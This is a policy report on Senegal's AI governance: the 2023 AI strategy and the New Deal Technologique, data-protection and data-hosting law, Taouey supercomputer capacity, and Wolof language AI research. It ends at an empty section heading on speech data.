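# Senegal's AI strategy and Francophone Africa's voice in AI governance

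## The 2023 AI strategy and the New Deal Technologique

Senegal is a former French colony in West Africa. French is its official language, and ministries, courts and most schools work in it. Most Senegalese speak Wolof, as a first or second language, and many speak little or no French. A public service that works only in French therefore excludes a large share of the people it is meant to serve, which is why Senegalese plans for artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly mention the national languages.

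Those plans come from two governments. President Macky Sall's government published the national AI strategy in 2023. Bassirou Diomaye Faye won the presidential election of March 2024 and took office on 2 April, with Ousmane Sonko as prime minister. He launched a ten-year digital plan, the New Deal Technologique (NDT), on 24 February 2025. On 25 May 2026 Faye appointed a new prime minister, Ahmadou Alhaminou Mohamed Lo, a former central banker who had served as a minister under Sonko. Sonko now presides over the National Assembly, where Lo presented the government's programme on 8 September in his *Déclaration de politique générale* (2026). Samba Diouf, whom allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) names as minister in July, now heads the digital ministry, which Alioune Sall led when the NDT began.

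### The 2023 strategy

The digital ministry published the strategy, which runs to 2028. Expertise France, the French state's technical cooperation agency, says in the Paris Peace Forum's *Stratégie Nationale IA du Sénégal* (2025) that it supported the drafting and implementation of the strategy. In an interview for Socialnetlink's *Le Sénégal trace sa voie vers un futur numérique avec l’IA* (2025), Mathieu Bécue, the attaché for innovation and the digital economy at the French embassy in Dakar, described the agency as heavily involved.

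The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public register of national AI policies, and its *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026) summarises the strategy. The ministry set four objectives, each named with a slogan. "L'IA catalyseur du PSE" makes AI a driver of the Plan Sénégal Émergent (PSE), the development plan of Sall's presidency. "IA for Good" concerns living conditions. "Ubuntu sur l'IA et Sénégal exemplaire", which uses a southern African word for shared humanity, is about solidarity with the rest of West Africa, with Senegal as the model. "L'IA en toute confiance" is about trust, ethics and national sovereignty.

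From these the ministry derived six orientations, which between them hold 52 actions:

- human capital, meaning training at every level;
- "From Lab to Market", meaning the passage from research to products;
- a national AI cluster, Cluster Sénégal IA;
- a regional AI hub for West Africa;
- "L'IA est l'affaire de tous" (AI is everyone's business);
- "L'IA en toute confiance" again, this time as a work programme.

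The ministry wanted a strategy because it saw a lively AI scene in which researchers, entrepreneurs, investors and officials had no common structure. It also found that the relevant laws, mostly more than ten years old, took too little account of AI ethics, yet were too protective and did too little to encourage innovation. Those two complaints about the law are in tension, and the ministry proposed a "flexible and balanced" framework in response. The framework would include regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply, and impact assessments for high-risk systems, which examine whom a system could harm and how. The ministry also proposed an AI governance body, a national ethics committee, a research and training institute, public money for AI research and start-ups, and a "data lake", a shared store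 of public and private data sorted by sector.

Only two of these commitments have a date in the OECD's summary. Senegal was to train about 90,000 people, from students to decision-makers, in data science and AI by 2028, and to set up the cluster by the end of 2025. The summary gives no budget for any of the 52 actions, and the OECD reports that nobody has evaluated the strategy.

### What the change of government kept

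Faye's government replaced the Plan Sénégal Émergent (PSE) with Vision Sénégal 2050 and a ten-year master plan for 2025–2034. The AI strategy's first objective therefore refers to a plan that is no longer in force. Expertise France's entry for the February 2025 Paris AI summit still describes the strategy as aligned with the PSE, though Faye launched the New Deal Technologique (NDT) that same month as the digital component of the new vision.

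The Government of Senegal's *New Deal Technologique Horizon 2034* does not mention the 2023 AI strategy but keeps some of that strategy's substance. Its section on AI repeats the English phrase "From Lab to Market" and applies it to agriculture, health, climate and the informal economy, where start-ups, researchers and industry are to develop products together. The section also repeats the promise of a national legal and ethical framework for AI.

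Other parts are new. The government plans a central body for both cybersecurity and AI, and it wants Senegal to become a key actor in global AI governance and defend African interests there. It also plans to use AI in public administration, to automate repetitive work and make predictions, and in schools, as tutors.

The NDT does not mention the state's earlier commitments to the ethics committee, the sandboxes, the impact assessments and the AI cluster, or the figure of 90,000. The new central body is not an obvious substitute for the old governance body, since its stated purpose is to pool resources and encourage collaboration and does not mention supervising AI systems. A general promise of an ethical framework could still cover all of this in time.

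The government does not appear to have formally revised its 2023 AI strategy. In a 2024 presentation of the new digital plan, the Government of Senegal listed the strategy among the plans it had inherited and said that those plans in general were far from reaching their objectives. In May 2025 Ismaïla Camara, who writes Socialnetlink's editorials, called for an urgent revision to bring the strategy into line with the NDT. However, the OECD's register page for the country, *AI initiatives from Senegal*, lists only the 2023 text, which the national contact point did not add until April 2026. In August 2026 Senegal submitted a paper, *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026), to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its abstract still includes the 2023–2028 strategy in the governance pillar of Senegal's approach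 to AI.

The state therefore treats the strategy as in force when dealing with international bodies, but there is less sign of this at home. Lo told the Assembly in September 2026 that AI would be at the centre of every project through "une stratégie accélérée d'usages sectoriels" (an accelerated strategy of uses by sector). That could mean a new document or just a way of working, and Lo did not give a date or describe its contents.

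### The New Deal Technologique and its targets

The NDT's four axes are digital sovereignty, the digitalisation of public services, the digital economy, and African leadership in digital technology. Officials divided the work into 12 programmes and 50 priority projects over ten years. AI has no programme of its own. The plan treats it, like cybersecurity, as part of every programme, so the budget does not show how much Senegal intends to spend on AI.

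The government opens the plan by assessing the previous digital strategy, for 2016–2025. The 2024 presentation gives a completion rate of 19% for the strategy as a whole, 12% for its 69 projects and 36% for its 28 reforms. If these rates count finished items, about eight projects and ten reforms were completed. The old strategy was priced at 1,361.3 billion CFA francs, more than the NDT. Officials also counted 970 administrative procedures, of which the previous management of the state's digital company had declared 34 to be online. When they checked, they found none that a citizen could complete entirely online, excluding those of the tax office, customs and the national school of administration.

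This is a new government's account of the previous government's work, and neither document explains how officials arrived at the rates. Still, the causes they give are common in projects of this kind: no single body was in charge, ministries built separate systems that could not exchange data, and spending was duplicated. The NDT's solution is central control of state digital projects. The government has at least begun that part, creating a Digital Governance Committee, GouvNum, in March 2025 to coordinate the projects.

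The targets for 2034 went up between the 2024 presentation and the published plan, while the price barely moved.

| | 2024 presentation | Published plan |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Indirect jobs | 150,000 | 200,000 |
| Graduates in digital fields | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Good-quality, affordable connectivity | 90% | 95% |
| Digital sector's share of GDP | 15% | 15% |
| Cost, billion CFA francs | 1,097 | 1,105 |

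Between the two documents, the target for direct jobs tripled and the target for graduates doubled, while planned spending rose by less than 1%. Neither document includes a calculation linking the spending to the jobs, so the later figures are best read as ambitions, not forecasts. The published plan also aims for at least 500 officially labelled start-ups, the storage of all sensitive data in Senegal, and a place among Africa's three largest exporters of digital services. Senegal ranked twelfth when the government wrote the plan, with about $500 million in such exports.

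In 2024 the ministry had a timetable for putting the 970 procedures online: 5% by the end of 2024, 30% by the end of 2025, 75% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. The published plan omits these useful interim targets and has only targets for 2034, by which time two more presidential elections will have passed.

### What it costs and who pays

The published cost of the New Deal Technologique (NDT) is 1,105 billion CFA francs. Dollar figures range from $1.8 billion in the U.S. Commerce Department's *Senegal Country Commercial Guide* to $1.95 billion in Quenum's *Senegal Moves New Technological Deal Into Operational Phase* (2026) and about $2 billion in Njoya and Quenum (2025). The differences reflect exchange rates and rounding, not growth in the plan. The CFA franc is pegged to the euro, so its dollar value rose when the dollar weakened in 2025. The American figure implies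 about 614 francs to the dollar, and the $2 billion figure about 550. Quenum also starts from a rounded 1,100 billion francs. In September 2026, Koussa's *Mondialisation de l’IA : la Fondation Gates annonce un investissement* equated $1 billion with 568 billion francs, and at that rate the NDT costs about $1.95 billion.

Of the 1,105 billion francs, the government counts 950 billion as "identified" and 155 billion as still to find. The identified money includes 800 billion that the state expects to provide through the Vision 2050 budget and 150 billion from private sources. Njoya and Quenum confuse the currencies and give the missing part as $155 million, but 155 billion francs is roughly $270 million.

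There are two reasons to doubt that the funding gap is so small. The first is that the government's own figures are inconsistent. The 2024 presentation puts the gap for all 12 programmes at 147 billion, but its budget sheets for the individual programmes show a total of about 317 billion without funding. The largest programme by far, which has a budget of 360 billion for applications in health, education, agriculture, finance and other sectors, is short by 210 billion on its own. The published plan has no such breakdown, so it is unclear whether officials found the difference or merely reclassified it.

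The other reason is the state's finances. Audits after the 2024 election uncovered large debts that the previous government had not declared. Lo put public sector debt at about 132% of GDP at the end of 2024. The government cut its deficit from 13.7% of GDP in 2024 to 6.4% in 2025, but Lo acknowledged that it did so partly by giving up public investment. On 1 September 2026 it announced a plan to restructure its debt. The 800 billion francs would have to come from the same reduced investment budget. Lo still kept the NDT and named the sovereign cloud, state-controlled computing for sensitive public data, as its most important line of work. Lo also ruled that no major project will start without a finished study and complete financing. Because the plan has an acknowledged funding gap, this rule will probably delay some of the 50 projects.

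### Delivery so far

The AI strategy's most concrete offshoot is Sen Hub IA, a programme the French embassy launched with the digital ministry in May 2024. It runs until 2026 or 2027. Bécue described its parts in the Socialnetlink interview. Summer schools teach university lecturers about generative AI and its uses in business and government; the first took place in April 2025 at Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar. Graduates take certificate courses as data analysts, data scientists or deep-learning engineers. Grants help companies and public bodies hire a graduate to build a prototype. The programme also supports AI Hub Sénégal, a federation of local AI associations, and a collection of translation data.

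Sen Hub IA is meant to reach about 150 lecturers and 200 graduates and to pay for 100 grants. If each grant goes to a different person, that makes 450 people, or 0.5% of the strategy's target of 90,000. This comparison is rough. The totals are plans, not results, and some grants may go to graduates of the courses, which would lower the count. Sen Hub IA is also only one programme, universities and private schools train people too, and lecturers pass on what they learn. Still, to reach 90,000 in the five years from 2024 to 2028, Senegal would have to train 18,000 people a year, which would take forty programmes of this size every year. The OECD's entry has no count of how many people it has trained so far.

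In April 2026, four months after the deadline for the cluster, the OECD still described it only as part of the strategy's plans. Public funding for AI start-ups was also slow. Bécue said in May 2025 that no support programme for them existed yet; Sen Hub IA was still designing one for about twenty companies, with a seed fund. In the same issue, Isidore Diouf, the head of the state digital company Sénégal Numérique, called venture capital almost non-existent in the country and said the state should be the first investor.

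The NDT has produced more, though little of it is AI. The government launched its flagship projects in March 2026, thirteen months after Faye presented the plan. Quenum describes three platforms: e-Senegal, a single entry point for administrative procedures; e-Consulat, for Senegalese abroad; and SenTrésor, for paying taxes, customs duties and local fees. Government departments exchange data through a shared system behind these platforms, so citizens have to supply each piece of information only once. This addresses the diagnosed problem of separate, incompatible systems quite directly. But Quenum does not say how many procedures are online, so the launch cannot be compared with the 30% that the ministry had promised for the end of 2025.

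The AI part of the plan came with foreign money. On 24 September 2025, Senegal signed an agreement worth more than $10 million with the Gates Foundation at the United Nations in New York. Njoya and Quenum reported that it was to pay for a universal digital identity, an AI hub for health and agriculture, and a "delivery unit" to monitor projects. Ten million dollars is about 5.7 billion CFA francs, or half a per cent of the NDT's cost, so the foundation is paying for specific parts of the plan rather than closing its funding gap.

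The hub took another thirteen months. The government and the foundation launched it in Dakar on 29 October 2026 as the Senegal AI Scaling Hub, according to Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle : le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes* (2026). Whitehead (2026) writes in *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar* that the hub is meant to move AI from pilot projects into working use, in health among other fields. Ba (2026), in *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l’IA*, adds that the wider programme still includes the secure identity for every citizen and the delivery unit. After five weeks, it is too early to expect results. The emphasis on scaling is sensible in principle, since many digital projects in Senegal have failed to reach users, and the hub's success should be judged by how many clinics or farmers use a system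 it has backed.

Work on data is at an earlier stage. On 21 and 22 September 2026 the digital ministry held a workshop to validate a national blueprint for making economic and social use of data, including for AI services. Koussa (2026), in *Données et IA : le Sénégal finalise sa feuille de route nationale*, reports that the work began in June with support from Smart Africa, an alliance of African states on digital policy, and from GIZ, the German development agency. Senegal, Kenya and Lesotho are the three pilot countries. After the workshop, the ministry still had to work the participants' comments into the text before finalising it. Here too, the new plan overlaps with an earlier one. The Government of Senegal's *Stratégie Nationale des Données*, which runs from 2023 to 2028, already provided for a national platform for data exchange and for a check that the rules on data favour AI.

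The newest item, the "Senegal AI Factory", is so far only an announcement, which the country presented at an event in Tokyo. An August report, allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026), describes the aim as a complete AI ecosystem that would attract investors.

In September, Prime Minister Lo spoke bluntly to the Assembly about this pattern, saying that the first years of Vision 2050 had shown very weak structuring, slow starts and irregular follow-up, and that announcements had too often come before execution. Lo said it was better to announce fifteen projects and deliver twelve than to announce fifty and deliver six. The remark concerned the government's large projects in general, but the NDT also has fifty projects. Lo also promised to publish progress indicators every quarter, and the number of procedures that citizens can now complete online would be a good first one.

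## Data protection, data centres and computing power

The AI Scaling Hub, the planned digital identity and the new public-service platforms depend on personal data. Law 2008-12, the *Loi sur la protection des données à caractère personnel*, contains the main rules for such data. President Abdoulaye Wade signed it on 25 January 2008. The law also created the Commission de protection des données personnelles (CDP), the independent authority that applies it. The CDP has eleven members, who serve four-year terms and may not take instructions from anyone. The president of the republic chooses three members. One seat belongs to the head of the state computing agency, although the CDP also oversees state systems. The law reserves another seat for a senator, but Senegal abolished its Senate in 2012.

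### Law 2008-12, applied to a health chatbot

Suppose a private clinic in Dakar offers patients a chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests what to do, and its language model runs on servers in another country.

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, for instance by an identification number or a physical, genetic, social or economic trait. Sensitive data covers religious, philosophical, political and trade-union opinions or activities, sex life, race, health, social-welfare measures, prosecutions and penalties. A phone number attached to a list of symptoms is therefore both personal and sensitive.

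The clinic decides why to collect the data, so it is the "responsable du traitement", the party responsible for the processing. The foreign company running the model is its subcontractor and may act only on the clinic's instructions, under a written contract. If the foreign company offers the chatbot directly to the public, it is less clear whether the law applies. The law covers a company outside Senegal only if it uses means of processing located in Senegal, and it does not specify whether a patient's own phone counts.

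Next, the clinic needs a legal ground, because the law bans processing health data, with ten exceptions. One exception is the patient's free, specific and informed consent, given in writing on any medium. If a chatbot speaks Wolof to people who cannot read, their spoken yes may not count as written consent. The separate article on health data mentions consent without requiring writing, and it also allows processing for diagnosis and care under the supervision of a health professional bound by secrecy. The clinic would therefore have a good case if a doctor or nurse supervised the chatbot, and a weaker one otherwise.

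The clinic must then go to the CDP. For most processing a declaration is enough: the CDP has a month, which it can extend once, to issue a receipt, and nobody may start without one. Some kinds of processing need prior authorisation:

- genetic data and health research;
- criminal records;
- biometric data, such as fingerprints;
- national identification numbers;
- the linking of separate files;
- work in the public interest, including historical, statistical and scientific work.

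Here the CDP has two months to decide, again with one extension, and its silence counts as approval. When the state itself processes data on subjects such as security, health or taxes, the government issues a regulation after hearing the CDP's opinion.

Read literally, the law requires only a declaration from the clinic, because treating patients is not health research. The clinic would need authorisation if the chatbot recognised patients by their voices or asked for their identity numbers. In practice, the CDP often requires authorisation for digital products. Mobile applications and web platforms accounted for 30 of the 65 authorisations it granted in the first nine months of 2025.

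Sending the conversations abroad is probably the hardest step. The clinic must inform the CDP beforehand, and the receiving country must sufficiently protect privacy and fundamental rights. The law does not list the countries that qualify. If a country's protection is insufficient, the patient's express consent can justify a transfer only when it is occasional and not massive, and a chatbot that forwards every message does not meet that condition. The clinic could argue that its contract with the patient makes the transfer necessary, but it would be safer to ask the CDP to authorise the whole series of transfers based on the clinic's safeguards.

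The model's owner may also want to train on the conversations. The law forbids any later use incompatible with the purpose for which the clinic collected the data, so the clinic could not simply pass the conversations on. For ordinary personal data, Senegal's law is stricter than the European Union's in one respect, because it does not let companies rely on their own "legitimate interests" instead of consent, as European companies sometimes may. An AI company that collects Senegalese social media posts for training would need consent or one of a few narrow alternatives, such as a legal obligation or a contract with the person. However, the ban on processing sensitive data does not apply to what people have manifestly made public themselves.

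The rule on automated decisions is narrow. No court may use an automated assessment of someone's personality to judge their behaviour, and nobody may make a decision with legal effects based solely on an automated profile. A chatbot's advice to rest or see a doctor has no legal effect, so the rule does not apply. An insurer that used a chatbot conversation to refuse cover would be more likely to fall under the rule, but the law exempts decisions about a contract if the person had a chance to comment.

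If the clinic breaks the law, the CDP can issue a warning or a formal notice with a deadline. If the clinic ignores the notice, the CDP can withdraw the clinic's authorisation, provisionally for three months and then permanently, or fine it between 1 million and 100 million CFA francs, roughly $1,800 to $176,000. The maximum fine would hurt a clinic but hardly matter to a large foreign technology company. In an emergency, the CDP can suspend the processing or lock the data for up to three months, or ban the processing. Criminal cases go to the public prosecutor, and the clinic can appeal to the Conseil d'État.

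### The CDP at work

The CDP publishes a report on its work every quarter. The table combines its *Avis trimestriel N°01-2025*, *Avis trimestriel N°02-2025* and *Avis trimestriel N°03-2025* (all 2025) with the figures for July to September 2026 from allAfrica's *Données personnelles au pays* (2026).

| | Jan–Mar 2025 | Apr–Jun 2025 | Jul–Sep 2025 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files handled | 105 | 96 | 90 | 214 |
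| Declarations | 83 | 73 | 68 | 139 |
| Requests for authorisation | 19 | 23 | 22 | 75 |
| Authorisations granted | 21 | 22 | 22 | 75 |
| Complaints | 6 | 5 | 7 | 13 |

In the third quarter of 2026, the CDP received more requests for authorisation than in the first three quarters of 2025 combined. The longer trend is uneven. The CDP's *Avis trimestriel* records 30 files for the last quarter of 2019 and 144 for the last quarter of 2021, more than in any of the first three quarters of 2025.

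Most of this work has little to do with AI. Of the 211 receipts that the CDP issued in those nine months of 2025, 117 were for ordinary security cameras in businesses and homes. Still, in reviewing cameras it has developed a fairly consistent position on facial recognition. In early 2025 it refused a drinks company, Harmony Beverages, because it considered facial recognition excessive for protecting a building, and in 2026 it refused an Auchan supermarket in Dakar that wanted the same kind of cameras. It does allow some biometric AI, and in the second quarter of 2025 it let the mobile-money company Wave identify customers by voice.

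The CDP also turned down the telecommunications regulator's request for phone numbers and transaction details from Wave, approving only technical, anonymised data.

The CDP's enforcement is weaker. Its three 2025 opinions record four formal notices and no fines. Two of the notices, to a bank and to the Canadian research funder IDRC, were for obstructing inspections. The CDP complained that some organisations kept postponing visits or refused its inspectors by citing remote working or an office move.

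Two complaints from 2025 show how the CDP handles AI. In the first, a doctor who heads the secretariat of the national AIDS council found a deepfake, a realistic AI-generated video, in which she appeared to praise a medicine she knew nothing about. The CDP sent the case to the police cybersecurity division, alerted its contact at Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, and closed the file after the video disappeared. In the second, a user objected that Meta had built its AI assistant into WhatsApp without asking for consent or offering a clear way to refuse. The CDP asked Meta for an explanation, and the case was still open at the end of the quarter.

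The CDP later issued a general warning about AI-generated images and videos of public figures, religious leaders and ordinary citizens, often made without their consent. Laïka-Ba (2025) reported its statement on 8 October 2025 in *Misuse of AI*. The CDP condemned the practice, reminded the makers that they risked legal penalties and asked platforms to improve their detection tools. In November 2026 it issued another alert, about fraud using cloned voices and deepfakes, as Bassene (2026) reported in *Protection des données*.

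### A reform seven years old

The CDP began work on reforming the data-protection rules in 2019. According to SenePlus' *La CDP veut renforcer la protection des données des citoyens*, its president, Ousmane Thiongane, told a drafting workshop in Saly that he wanted a new law and decree to counter threats from AI, robotics and big data, and to fit the national strategies on AI and data. These aims do not show what an AI developer would have to do differently.

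The reform has not passed, and in the third quarter of 2026 the CDP was still deciding cases under the 2008 law. The officials at Saly gave no reason for the delay, but their priorities differed somewhat. Thiongane stressed protection, while Aissatou Jeanne Sy, a director at the digital ministry, wanted to separate sensitive data from data that entrepreneurs could use to create products and jobs. The 2023 AI strategy contained the same tension between protecting data and using it. That tension may have slowed the drafting, as may the change of government, though neither seems enough to explain seven years of delay. Parliament can move faster. The digital security bill (no. 25/2026) had become law by September 2026.

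In September 2026, the CDP hosted Francophone African data-protection authorities in Dakar, the same month as a regional workshop on AI regulation at the National Assembly. Thiongane told the authorities that a digital economy without trust could not last (allAfrica, *La confiance des citoyens, condition de la transformation numérique*, 2026). At the same event Abdoulaye Tall, who chairs the Assembly's laws committee, called for African authorities to have stronger means of action (allAfrica, *Un parlementaire sénégalais plaide pour le renforcement des moyens des autorités*, 2026). As chair, Tall is well placed to press for the bill in Senegal.

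Until it passes, several AI harms fall outside the law:

- A chatbot can give dangerous medical advice without misusing anyone's data, and nobody has to test it before release.
- A system can work well in French and badly in Wolof.
- An employer can let software rank applicants, as long as a person signs the final decision.
- Political disinformation that shows no real person involves no personal data at all.

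Deepfakes of real people are a partial exception because a face is personal data, but the CDP can do little against an anonymous maker. The law also does not require organisations to report data breaches to the CDP or to the people affected.

### Keeping the state's data in Senegal

Law 2026-20, on critical information infrastructure and digital security, affects any AI service that works for the state. President Faye signed it on 10 September 2026, and the government published it on 17 October. Its main rule, according to allAfrica's *Promulgation de la loi sur la protection des IIC* (2026), is that state services, and private partners that perform a public service, must host and process their data in Senegal. The government can grant only temporary exemptions, by regulation, for compelling reasons.

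Because the new law covers processing as well as storage, a public hospital that used the clinic's chatbot would need an exemption even if it stored every record in Dakar, since the model would process each question on a foreign server. A ministry would also need an exemption to summarise citizens' files with a foreign company's model over the internet. The NDT's hosting target for 2034 covers only sensitive data, but the new law already applies to all data held by the state.

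A new national cybersecurity authority will approve private hosting companies based partly on the nationality of their shareholders, managers and staff and the location of their equipment. These criteria could determine what role remains for Google, which signed a memorandum with the government on a sovereign cloud in 2024. Decrees must still define how the authority will work. The penalties are heavier than the CDP's. Operators of critical systems face fines of up to 800 million CFA francs, or 1% to 5% of turnover for especially serious failings. They must also report serious incidents immediately and provide the available information within 24 hours, which partly fills the 2008 law's gap on breaches.

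In June 2021 President Macky Sall opened a national data centre in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar, and told the government to move its data and platforms there from foreign servers. A Chinese loan paid for the centre, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, supplied equipment and technical help. More investment is coming. DG Trésor, the economic department of the French finance ministry, lists the modernisation of data centres and of the SHARE submarine cable as one of five Senegalese projects that share 162.4 billion CFA francs.

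Several members of parliament doubt that this amounts to sovereignty. allAfrica's *L'hébergement des données personnelles au coeur de la plénière* (2026) reports that in the August debate on the bill, Alioune Bèye complained that Senegal talks about sovereignty while entrusting data as sensitive as blood groups to foreign companies. Bèye also said that foreigners manage the national identity cards, with Senegalese companies as subcontractors. Fama Ba wanted Senegal to design and secure its own systems, with the public online university, Université numérique Cheikh Hamidou Kane, in a leading role. Maïmouna Dieng supported the bill but asked what staff, equipment and money the new authority would receive.

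Samba Diouf, the digital minister, replied that the law would assign essential security services to approved providers and build an industry around trusted national companies. In allAfrica's *Sécurité numérique* (2026), the government also concedes that the exemptions for hosting abroad exist because Senegal depends on foreign technology.

Both sides have a point. Hosting at home puts the data under Senegalese courts and prevents a foreign provider from cutting off access. But Senegal still depends on suppliers for equipment, repairs and software updates, and on lenders for money, as the Diamniadio centre shows. Dieng's question seems the most useful, because attackers have already reached state systems. Ba cited recent cyberattacks on the public bodies responsible for civil registration, taxes and public accounts, though the report of the debate gives neither dates nor the amount of data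 lost. The civil registry is an especially valuable target. By March 2025 the state had digitised more than 19 million of its records, according to the CDP. In the following quarter, members of the public warned the CDP that the websites of several ministries and public bodies could leak data.

### Taouey and what it could train

If the state has to process its data in Senegal, it needs computers there that can run AI models. The best-known candidate is Taouey, the national supercomputer, which the public body CINERI runs for universities and researchers. The French company Atos built it, and France backs Go Taouey, a project to support the machine after its slow start.

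Taouey's published peak speed is 537.6 teraflops, or 537.6 trillion arithmetic operations per second. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) × the number of training tokens (the words or pieces of words it learns from) operations. The estimates below assume that training runs at 30% of peak speed, about 161 trillion operations per second, and that nobody else is using the machine.

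| Task | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt an existing 7-billion-parameter model with 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 7 hours |
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 9 days |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 14 months |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 16.5 years |

The second and third rows assume 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, but developers now often use far more, as in the last row. The estimates also assume that the peak refers to 64-bit numbers, the usual format for rating supercomputers. AI developers mostly train with 16-bit numbers, which suitable processors handle several times faster. A fourfold speedup would cut the 14 months to about three and a half, and the 16.5 years to about four.

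Even then, Taouey is much better suited to adapting existing models than to building large ones. Adapting models would be enough for many purposes, including work on Wolof, but the starting model would usually come from a foreign company. The dependence that worries members of parliament would then be on foreign models instead of foreign servers.

Running a trained model takes much less arithmetic than training it, about two operations per parameter for each token. At the same efficiency, Taouey would produce a 400-token answer from a 7-billion-parameter model in about a thirtieth of a second, although moving the model's data through memory would slow it down. This favours SENEGAL-AI, a shared language-model service that was designed at Cheikh Anta Diop University and that Senegal presented in its August 2026 paper to the ITU. Sharing it would save universities and public bodies from each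 buying hardware. But the service would have to answer at any hour, whereas research supercomputers usually work through a queue of jobs.

The Senegal AI Factory announced in Tokyo might add computing power, but so far it does not oblige the state or any company to buy any processors. If it becomes a major state project, Prime Minister Lo's rule on finished studies and complete financing will also apply to it.

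## Research, training and AI in Wolof

Adapting a foreign model to Wolof takes little computing power, but it requires training data and researchers who know the language. Senegal's research community is small and active, and much of its work comes from volunteers or Senegalese researchers abroad.

### Who trains and employs the researchers

The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS), a network of postgraduate centres, opened its Senegalese centre in 2011 in Mbour, on the coast south of Dakar. The network also runs the African Master's in Machine Intelligence, which the Senegalese researcher Moustapha Cissé founded with money from Google and Facebook. The course began in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2018, and AIMS has since taught it in Senegal. It recruits from the whole continent, so its graduate numbers do not measure Senegal's own supply of AI specialists.

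The polytechnic school in Dakar and Gaston Berger University in Saint-Louis, both public, have researchers working on the national languages. Two private schools, the Dakar Institute of Technology and GoMyCode, help teach the certificate courses of Sen Hub IA, the French-backed programme. According to Socialnetlink, nobody had listed the country's AI and data science courses until that programme began doing so in 2025.

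*Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages*, a survey by Mbaye, Mbengue and colleagues (2026), is the fullest account of the research. Of the publications it covers, 42% came from Senegal, 19% from elsewhere in Africa and 39% from other continents. Senegalese researchers lead in work that needs close knowledge of a language, such as dictionaries, grammars and spell checkers. International teams produce most of the work on speech recognition, translation and large language models, which needs more money and hardware.

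Mbaye and colleagues also describe a brain drain, in which better fellowships and salaries abroad leave West Africa with many junior researchers and few experienced mentors. Two of the strongest recent Wolof projects come from France, one from Orange's research division and the other partly from LORIA, a computing laboratory in Nancy. France's role is mixed, since its embassy pays for training in Senegal but in 2024 also gave about eight students scholarships for master's degrees in France.

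Much of the activity outside the universities takes place through GalsenAI, a non-profit community that volunteers started in 2018. It holds talks, practical workshops and hackathons, teaches courses with the chip company Nvidia, and publishes data and models. Its members told Socialnetlink that they lack money and computing power. They also said that English is an obstacle, with English-speaking guests drawing much smaller audiences than French-speaking ones.

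AI Hub Sénégal is a newer federation of such groups. Its members include GalsenAI, the Institut des algorithmes du Sénégal, the Senegalese AI association and the Dakar branch of Women in Machine Learning and Data Science. The founders wanted to stop groups from duplicating work for the same people, and to bring researchers closer to companies.

### The 2024 Deep Learning Indaba

The Deep Learning Indaba is the main annual meeting of African AI researchers. The 2024 edition ran from 1 to 7 September at Amadou Mahtar Mbow University in Dakar, under the Wolof theme *Xam-Xamlé*, roughly "gather knowledge and share it". According to the organisers' impact report (Deep Learning Indaba, 2025), 617 people took part, chosen from 2,775 applicants. The participants came from 67 countries, 37 of them African, and 40% were women. Daouda Tandiang Djiba, the general chair, later spoke of 47 African countries,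 but that is how many the organisers selected to hold national events that year.

A quarter of participants at the Indaba were more comfortable in French than in English. This figure measures language preference, not how many people came from Francophone countries, but it suggests that English dominated even in Dakar. For the first time at an Indaba, Google DeepMind offered practice job interviews in French.

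Before the meeting, *Bataxal from an AI Enthusiast* (Djiba, 2024) called it a sign that Senegal was ready to become a leading hub in West and Francophone Africa. The lasting results were more modest. The tutorials are still free online, project teams received mentors for some months, and the same university hosted a national follow-up for about 300 people in November 2024. The organisers admit that they have only anecdotal evidence of the effects on careers. They also distributed about $500,000 for African language data, but none of the projects they list is specifically about a Senegalese language.

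### Why Wolof is hard for AI

More than 80% of Senegalese speak Wolof, but they write it much less. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues at Orange report that they could collect only 13 million tokens of ordinary Wolof text. The developers of AfriqueLLM, a family of models for African languages, left Wolof out because they required at least 90 million tokens per language.

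Wolof is written in two scripts. Most digital text uses the Latin alphabet, while people who went to Quranic schools often write in Ajami, an adapted Arabic alphabet common in religious texts and traditional medicine. The broadest Ajami collection that Mbaye and colleagues found has fewer than 70 entries for any Senegalese language. An AI system trained on internet text will therefore learn from almost no Ajami writing.

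Wolof has an official Latin spelling, but few people use it because schools taught entire generations only in French. Online, most people improvise, often with French spelling conventions. Use of the official spelling may slowly increase. In the 2025–26 school year, a bilingual teaching programme covered 7,325 of Senegal's 11,181 primary schools, though it was short of textbooks and trained teachers.

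Speech poses further problems for AI systems. City dwellers switch between Wolof and French within a sentence, so a system has to recognise both languages. Wolof also distinguishes words by vowel length, so the system has to detect the length correctly and then spell it.

### How spelling distorts the scores

Researchers usually judge speech recognition by word error rate. They compare a machine's transcript with a human one and count the words it got wrong (substitutions), missed (deletions) and added (insertions):

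Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

A common reply to a greeting is *Maa ngi fi rekk*, "I'm fine" (literally "I am just here"). In French-style spelling, this might become *Mangui fi rek*, which any Wolof speaker would understand. Compared with the first spelling, this has two substitutions (*Mangui* for *Maa*, *rek* for *rekk*) and one deletion (*ngi*). Three errors in four words make a word error rate of 75%. If the machine instead wrote *fa* ("there") for *fi* ("here") and spelled everything else correctly, the rate would be only 25%, although the meaning would be wrong.

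Character error rate makes the same comparison character by character, so it penalizes small spelling differences less. *Mangui fi rek* has four errors in 15 characters, counting spaces, or 27%. Neither measure shows whether the listener would get the right message.

### Speech data and recognition systems

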